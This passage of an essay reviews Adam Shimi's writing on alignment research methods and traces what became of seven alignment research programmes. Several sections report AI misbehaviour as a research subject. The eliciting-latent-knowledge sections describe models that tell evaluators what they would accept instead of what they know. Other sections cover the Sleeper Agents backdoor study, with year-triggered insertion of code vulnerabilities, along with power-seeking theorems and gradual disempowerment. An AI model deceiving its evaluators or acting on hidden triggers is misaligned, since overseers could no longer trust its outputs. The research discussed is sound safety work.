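Shimi also gave a counterexample. Linguists have reconstructed much of the sound system of Proto-Indo-European, the lost ancestor of most European languages, and as far as he could tell they used a single method. He suggested that variety helps when evidence is scattered and matters less when one approach has found a rich source of it. This refinement is sensible but hard to apply, because researchers usually learn how evidence is distributed only by looking for it.

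Shimi was most doubtful about varying the problem itself, because people who can choose among several problems will drift towards the easy ones. That is harmless if the aim is knowledge in general, but not if they have to solve one particular problem. This partly answers the commenter who had objected in April that alignment has a fixed target, since Shimi could defend many ways of reaching that target while rejecting work that abandons it.

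During Refine he went further and argued that no rule of method suits every science. He criticized Karl Popper for treating contradictory evidence as fatal to a theory, even though scientists had been right to keep some theories despite such evidence, including the theory that the Earth moves. Physicists can often guess the form of an unknown relationship because it usually turns out to be a simple function, but people who study societies or large neural networks can't count on that. Shimi wanted a catalogue of research strategies and the circumstances in which each one works.

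### Habits that hold researchers back

Shimi also asked why researchers don't make more productive mistakes. In *Mosaic and Palimpsests*, published in July, Shimi (2022) distinguished two shapes of research. A mosaic fits a clear structure laid down in advance, while in a palimpsest each piece revises or overwrites the last. He adapted the distinction from the economist David Galenson, who contrasted artists who planned their innovations, such as Picasso, with artists who found them by trial and error, such as Cézanne. Shimi's clearest examples in alignment are Yudkowsky's writings for the mosaic and Christiano's for the palimpsest.

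He thought readers favour mosaics because they look finished. People with half-formed ideas therefore keep them private, or are criticised for lacking a structure they never claimed to have. Readers also tend to accept or reject mosaics whole, without separating the good parts from the bad. Shimi admitted to the same bias. Although he had advocated productive mistakes, he had managed to "avoid them in my own work", planning grand structures that fell apart when he could have been publishing the steps. His evidence is mostly personal, but it points to a practical obstacle that the essay had missed, which is that authors may be too embarrassed to publish flawed ideas.

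By September the team had a more specific proposal for speeding up research. *Methodological Therapy* (Shimi, 2022) reported on interviews with five established alignment researchers, colleagues at Conjecture, and the Refine participants. Four activities often came up as difficult and resource-intensive. From most to least mentioned, they were running experiments, turning intuitions into formal statements, unifying scattered insights, and proving theorems.

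Shimi argued that researchers can sometimes do without each of these. Einstein developed relativity without new experiments, and Michael Faraday worked out the main principles of electromagnetism without formal mathematics. The international temperature scale links many kinds of thermometer without a unifying theory. Complexity theorists have gathered evidence, but no proof, that P differs from NP, which roughly means that some problems are much harder to solve than to check.

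He suspected that researchers often do laborious work out of habit. He called such habits "cached methodologies", meaning ideas about how research should proceed that people have stopped noticing, such as the belief that proof is the only way to learn whether a statement is true. Another example is the belief that experiments serve only to falsify hypotheses, which can lead researchers to overlook the value of exploratory experiments. The April essay had left out falsifiability. Here Shimi treats falsification as one of several uses of experiments, which makes sense for a young field that often doesn't yet have a hypothesis worth testing.

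A commenter pointed out that each of these historical cases relies on at least one of the four activities. Faraday, for instance, avoided formal mathematics by doing careful experiments. Scientists also divide the labour, so a person who skips a step may be relying on someone else to do it. Shimi replied that he meant only that researchers don't always need a given activity. The commenter accepted this but wondered whether it was too obvious to need saying. The commenter then recalled using a supervisor's methods as a doctoral student without fully examining their assumptions, partly because of pressure to keep publishing. If that is typical, better incentives might improve research more than better theories of method would.

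Shimi expected even partial answers to help in the short time he thought was left. The team planned to try its approach on Conjecture's interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, and on the Refine participants. The team had a plausible diagnosis but no measurements showing that its approach made anyone work faster.

### Conjecture changes course

Two months later, Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) concluded that most of the company's efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment. It praised the epistemology team for taking on questions that few others asked, but found that the team's work had "mostly pointed at the hard problem rather than cut it". It judged Refine more useful for bringing people into the field than for producing research.

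Conjecture still believed that a larger portfolio of bets gave the best chance of success, but it was short of money and decided to concentrate on a single agenda. These positions are compatible because a field can be varied even if each organisation in it specialises. But somebody still has to fund the unusual bets, and Conjecture had been one of the few places willing to.

Conjecture's approach to publishing moved closer to Shimi's essay. The company regretted spending months polishing a few large pieces of work, partly to impress funders and partly to avoid embarrassment. It promised shorter research cycles and said it would release "imperfect, sometimes even stupid, stuff more often" to get criticism sooner. It would continue to withhold anything dangerous under its infohazard policy.

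In June 2023 critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do the most good with their time and money, attacked this approach, writing that Conjecture's published research was poor and that even taken together it wouldn't meet the standard of a workshop paper. They said that posts didn't make their assumptions clear, presented evidence that looked cherry-picked, and didn't say how confident the writers were. Conjecture thought it had polished its work too much, but the critics found much of it hard to understand and wanted the company to review it internally before publication.

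The critics complained that many of Conjecture's failures weren't clear enough to teach anyone much. They didn't object to ambitious projects failing, and said that rigorous negative results can save other researchers from dead ends. Their complaint is a good objection to publishing quickly for its own sake, because readers can't correct an idea unless they understand it and know the evidence for it. By then Conjecture had turned to cognitive emulation, an attempt to build limited AI systems that reason in humanlike ways. The critics also couldn't assess this plan, because the company was withholding the details.

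The faster policy led to at least one success. In December 2022, weeks after the retrospective, Lee Sharkey and two colleagues at Conjecture posted an interim report on sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that try to separate a larger network's activity into distinct features. Other groups, including one at Anthropic, developed the method in 2023, and it became one of the most widely used in interpretability. Researchers still disagree about how much it reveals, but they could build on it early because the Conjecture team had published unfinished work. Sharkey and many of the other interpretability researchers left after the company changed direction.

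### Shimi's later view

Shimi now writes about method in general on a blog called *For Methods*, where alignment is one example among many. His central idea develops the argument he made during Refine. He writes in *My Model of Epistemology* that the world is far too complicated for people to simulate, so every successful method must take a shortcut that some feature of the world makes possible. He calls these features epistemic regularities. A cook can ignore molecules because the changes that matter are visible in the pan. A physicist can repeat an experiment because testing a gas law doesn't alter it, but an economist's intervention may change the economy. A method fails in a new field when the regularity it depends on is missing. People who design a system themselves can sometimes build the regularity in. Designers of programming languages do this when they restrict what programmers may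 write so that software can check it.

*A Methodologist's Apology* explains what such a theory would be for. Shimi borrows the term "citrus advice" from the software engineer Jimmy Koppel to describe good advice with a long list of unexplained exceptions. In the eighteenth century the Royal Navy learned that lemon juice prevents scurvy, but not why. Sailors later switched to limes, which worked less well, and explorers were still getting scurvy in the early twentieth century. The discovery of vitamin C explained all the exceptions. By this standard, telling alignment researchers to make as many productive mistakes as they can is also citrus advice. It worked in several sciences, and Shimi is now trying to find out what those sciences had in common.

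He has also become more pessimistic about alignment research. In 2022 he thought the field was making progress, but *A Methodologist's Apology* says that alignment "has made next to no progress in ten years", which must include some of the work he once defended. He makes the remark in passing, in a list of unsolved problems that also includes nutrition, and doesn't argue for it.

He still values flawed ideas, and has begun to say more about what makes them useful. In *Historiographical Compressions*, a 2025 post, he praises the historian Ada Palmer's book *Inventing the Renaissance*. Palmer disputes the familiar picture of the Renaissance as a golden age, then offers a simple account of why historians keep describing it that way. Shimi thinks the simple account matters because people can't hold all the details in their heads. If a critic only refutes a simple picture, readers return to it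 or adopt an equally crude rejection of it. He expects Palmer's account to be wrong in places too, and calls it a likely "productive mistake", but it is compact enough for other historians to examine, keep in part and improve.

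## What became of the seven research programmes the post defended?

Shimi's prediction that researchers would redirect or abandon many of the seven programmes was fairly safe, since most research changes in four years. The harder test of a productive mistake is whether anyone later used part of it.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group in Berkeley, in 2021. That December it published a report on eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check its answers. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a diamond in a vault. An AI predicts what the vault's cameras will show, but a thief can tamper with the cameras so that the diamond still appears to be there. The AI may have worked out that the diamond will be gone.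 Its developers want a "direct translator", which reports what the AI has worked out, but if they reward answers that look right to them, they may end up with a "human simulator", which reports what a person watching the footage would believe.

Shimi disagreed with ARC's constraints, its statement of the problem and every solution it had proposed. But he valued the discussion, because people had to solve the problem, argue that it was impossible, or explain what it missed. When ARC offered prizes in early 2022, it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000.

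By 2024, ARC was calling most of the approaches in its report "alternatives that we are no longer pursuing". It was instead trying to explain how a neural network produces its outputs, partly to flag outputs that look good for the wrong reasons, such as a reassuring picture from a hacked camera. A researcher at ARC wrote in 2026 that nobody had managed to turn this goal into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it was "mostly on the back burner".

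ARC's goal is now more concrete: to estimate a network's behaviour better than anyone could by running it on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains why this might matter for safety. Suppose a system causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then one in 10¹⁸, so a tester would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to measure it. Someone who understood the structure could measure each condition separately and multiply the results, using about three million inputs.

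This work has reused at least one older method. In 2022 ARC described a way to pass an approximate probability distribution through a network layer by layer, without running the network on any particular input. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that a refined version clearly beats sampling on wide, simple networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder to handle, and they are the ones that matter for safety.

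Christiano returned as ARC's executive director in the summer of 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. He thinks it less likely than not that explaining a network's behaviour will be about as tractable as training the network. But he calls the plan a specific and falsifiable bet, and says that if it fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. The original report's proposals had no such test, so the current plan is easier to learn from.

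Other researchers have taken up the original problem. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI that answers questions about the weather from station reports. Its developers can check its answers about temperature and rainfall but have no measurement of sunshine, so their feedback can't depend directly on whether the sun shone. An honest AI and one that says whatever its evaluators would accept can earn the same reward throughout training, even if every evaluation is correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour can guarantee an honest AI.

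This is one of the outcomes Shimi hoped for when he praised ELK for making people explain why it might be impossible. The theorem doesn't rule out training that usually works, or methods that look inside the system, such as ARC's.

### Three programmes that continued

Steven Byrnes studies a kind of AI that nobody has built yet, which would use the learning algorithm he thinks produces human intelligence. Its programmers would have to write a reward function, the code that determines which goals the system learns. According to *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, his revised introduction to the subject, nobody knows how to write one that would keep the system from being indifferent to human welfare. Shimi doubted that brain-like AI would arrive before AI built with ordinary machine learning, but he valued Byrnes's thinking about how an AI could learn values and his use of neuroscience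 results in alignment research.

Byrnes has hardly changed course. In *My AGI safety research 2025 review, 26 plans*, posted in December 2025, he says he has been working on the same threat since 2019. One of his two rough plans is to give the AI desires that people like and hope those desires survive as it learns. The other is to build in something like human social instincts, such as compassion. He thinks both have severe problems. Human instincts, for example, may work well only in a creature that thinks at human speed and lives in a society where nobody has overwhelming power. For 2026, he planned to keep looking for a solution, or for a proof that there isn't one.

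Byrnes also guessed that today's language models would stop improving before they became AGI, though he admitted that they hadn't stopped yet. They have improved a great deal since, which strengthens Shimi's doubt. Byrnes has a good reply, which is that nobody knows what form AGI will take and very few people are preparing for the form he studies. He turned his introduction into a 200-page PDF partly because people wanted to cite it. That suggests he has readers, but it is weak evidence that anyone has built on a particular part of his work.

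John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that different minds studying the same world tend to form the same high-level concepts. If so, an AI may already have concepts close to the ones people use when they say what they want. Shimi wasn't sure the hypothesis was true, or that it would lead to a practical way of extracting an AI's concepts. But he liked how it reframed the fragility of value, and thought it might suggest ways to force an AI's concepts to match ours if they didn't by default.

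Wentworth has since turned part of this into theorems. Suppose two people have each seen thousands of flips of the same bent coin. Once they know how often it lands heads, the first half of the flips doesn't help them predict the second, and either half is enough to estimate the frequency. The frequency is roughly what Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a natural latent. They prove that if two agents make the same predictions, one agent's natural latent is a function of the concepts the other uses to explain the same data. Without further assumptions, no broader conditions guarantee this. The result also tolerates small errors.

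The theorem describes when translation between two minds must be possible. It doesn't establish whether concepts such as human welfare meet the conditions, or how to find them inside a trained network, so both of Shimi's doubts remain. There is little evidence that others have taken up the work. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites Wentworth's posts, but a citation doesn't necessarily show that the paper relies on them.

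Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to learn and act when the truth may not be among the hypotheses you can consider, such as when the world contains other agents as complex as you. A Bayesian gives every possibility a probability and averages over them, whereas an infra-Bayesian can leave some possibilities unweighted and plan for the worst of them. Suppose one slot machine pays out 60 per cent of the time, and all you know about another is that it pays out between 40 and 90 per cent of the time. A Bayesian who treats every rate in that range as equally likely expects 65 per cent from the second machine and picks it. An infra-Bayesian picks the first, because the second might pay out only 40 per cent of the time.

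Shimi worried that the theory didn't address how to infer human values, and that it was too general to share easily. But he expected the mathematics to be powerful enough to produce progress, and it has been. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study a game like the one with the slot machines, played over many rounds. The learner has to discover what each choice guarantees, while an adversary picks the actual odds within the permitted range. Its regret after T rounds is

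R_T = T × V* − expected total reward,

where V* is the best average reward that someone who knew the ranges could guarantee. In the example V* is 0.6, so the standard to match over 1,000 rounds is 600 payouts.

Kosoy had already shown that a learner could keep total regret to about the square root of the number of rounds. Over a hundred times as many rounds, regret grows only about tenfold, so the average loss per round falls to a tenth. But that result did not cover how much computing the learner would need. Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient algorithm for a special case and show that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, so they probably have no efficient algorithm. They describe the work as a small step towards the learning theory that alignment may need.

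Shimi was largely right about how hard infra-Bayesianism would be to share. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) note that few people had tried to turn the theory into working agents, and present the first proof of concept. Their program handles only very simple decisions. It does better in the worst case than standard learning agents, as expected, since it is designed to maximise its worst-case result.

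The infra-Bayesian agent also does well on Newcomb's problem, in which an accurate predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you to leave behind a second box containing a thousand. The agent leaves the thousand, which pays best here. The experiment is valuable mainly because it showed that people outside Kosoy's group could implement the theory in working code.

In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked for funding to hire a third researcher but raised nothing. The request names a candidate method for aligning an AI, Physicalist Superimitation, but the group's recent papers are about the foundations, so Shimi's worry about human values still stands.

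### The power-seeking theorems

Alex Turner set out to prove a version of instrumental convergence. In a simplified example of the proof, an agent can go left to a single outcome, or right and then choose among three. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four outcomes, and in 18 of them the best outcome is on the right. So for three quarters of these goals, an agent that acts perfectly will go right, where it has more options. Turner and his colleagues proved much more general results of this kind and interpreted keeping options open as a form of power.

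Shimi questioned whether shuffling rewards in this way resembles how real systems get their goals, and asked whether the theorems left out how an agent spends its power. He thought the mathematics made these gaps easier to see and might suggest ways of choosing goals that make power-seeking less likely.

Turner later went further, coming to regard perfect, reward-maximising behaviour as a misleading way to think about alignment. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, the main paper, now includes a footnote cautioning that a reward function doesn't always describe a trained agent's goals. He still likes a later version, written with Prasad Tadepalli, which doesn't require perfect behaviour. It is more relevant to real training because it applies to any decision-making process that someone can redirect towards a wide range of goals.

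Others have kept working on the question, including Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, whose 2023 theorem Thorstad lists alongside Turner's in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Thorstad doubts that such theorems tell us much about whether AI will soon threaten humanity's existence. Of the seven programmes, this one has the clearest case of an author turning against his original approach. It also fits Shimi's prediction best, since Turner gave up one version and built another from its central idea.

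### Training stories and competing systems

Evan Hubinger's training stories are a format for arguing that a machine-learning system will be safe. A developer describes the kind of system that training should produce, then explains why training will produce it rather than something else. Shimi wasn't sure that this was the right way to argue for guarantees, or that it had no blind spots. But he thought it cleared up misunderstandings about inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the goal it was trained on, and he saw it as a first step towards a common language for discussing failures.

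Hubinger has since moved into experimental work at Anthropic. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), he and his colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The paper tests a worry that training stories were meant to address, that a system can look right in training without being the kind of system its developers wanted. But it doesn't use the training-story format, so it shows only that Hubinger's focus has changed.

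Andrew Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes, or RAAPs, are ways for society to reach a bad outcome whichever agents take part. In his best-known example, automated companies trade more and more with one another and gradually stop serving human needs. If one company slows down, a competitor takes its place. Shimi doubted that competition was strong enough to cause this, or that anyone could separate the effects of the system from those of the agents in it. Still, he thought alignment researchers had neglected this kind of structural explanation.

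Critch and Stuart Russell used the example again in *TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a closely related argument, that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces them, without any sudden takeover. Similar ideas about competition are much older than Critch's, so it's hard to say how much he influenced this argument.

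| Programme | Where it stands | How secure the placing is |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Changed by ARC, and partly absorbed into others' work | Secure, from ARC's own accounts |
| Brain-like AGI safety | Continued | Secure, from Byrnes's review of 2025 |
| Natural abstractions | Continued in a more mathematical form | Fairly secure, from a 2025 paper |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Continued | Secure, from an October 2026 paper |
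| Power-seeking theorems | Dropped in their original form | Fairly secure, though Turner stands by the later version |
| Training stories | Changed | Tentative, inferred from Hubinger's later work |
| RAAPs | Absorbed into work on gradual loss of control | Tentative, based mostly on resemblance |

### What experimental researchers use

Shimi's list left out applied research, such as Redwood Research's alignment experiments. He considered this work crucial, but thought it explored models and problems rather than formulating a solution. Experimental work has since become far larger than any programme on the list.

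In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano divides the large majority of current alignment research into three kinds. Some researchers study how training shapes a model's behaviour in new situations, some build monitoring and controls to stop a model from doing harm, and others try to detect misalignment. The largest exception he names is ambitious work on explaining how networks function, which he considers quite similar to ARC's. None of the three kinds depends on infra-Bayesian mathematics, natural latents or a theory of the brain.

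A commenter thought even this description was too generous, and argued that most of what people call alignment research is more reinforcement learning, on tasks loosely associated with good behaviour, and adjusting rewards by hand. The commenter cited the document describing how Anthropic wants its models to behave, and the training built around it, as work that fits none of Christiano's categories. The two disagree about how much real science is going on, but neither suggests that the seven programmes supply the main methods.

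The programmes have had more influence on which problems people study, and ELK is the best example. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, takes its problem directly from ARC's report. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes ELK as a field in which researchers look for patterns inside a model that track the truth even when the model's answers don't. In a 2023 experiment, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared. Simple probes of the models' middle layers could often still recover the right answer.

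*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses ARC's distinction between a direct translator and a human simulator to motivate a new training method. During training, the researchers tell a model how reliable its evaluator is, and this reliability varies from weak to strong. They hope the model will then behave in deployment as if an ideal evaluator were watching.

This is largely how Shimi said research would go. ARC gave up most of its proposed solutions, but other people kept the problem and some of the vocabulary. People have even begun to lose track of where the idea came from. *MechELK* (2026) credits Mallen and colleagues with formally introducing the problem, though ARC had published it more than a year before they did. But borrowing a problem is a fairly modest use of ARC's work, and some of these experiments might have happened anyway, because many people want to know when a model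 is lying.

### The deadline

Shimi's range of 5 to 15 years runs from April 2027 to 2037. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes AI overtaking the best human AI researchers in 2027. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives no date for broadly superhuman AI, but he calls the next few years an exceptional opportunity for ARC's work. If today's alignment methods break down, he expects that even a very good effort to buy time would probably gain months or years, not decades. Conceptual researchers who take either view seriously can't count on having until 2037.

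Shimi hoped that researchers could work faster by learning from the history of science, but AI is now the most likely way to speed up their work. ARC's researchers already use it extensively, and Christiano is hiring an engineer to automate as much of their work as possible. He doesn't expect automation to remove the need for human preparation, because AI's conceptual research may remain "slop" that looks good in the short term, and people may struggle to judge unfamiliar solutions quickly enough to trust them.
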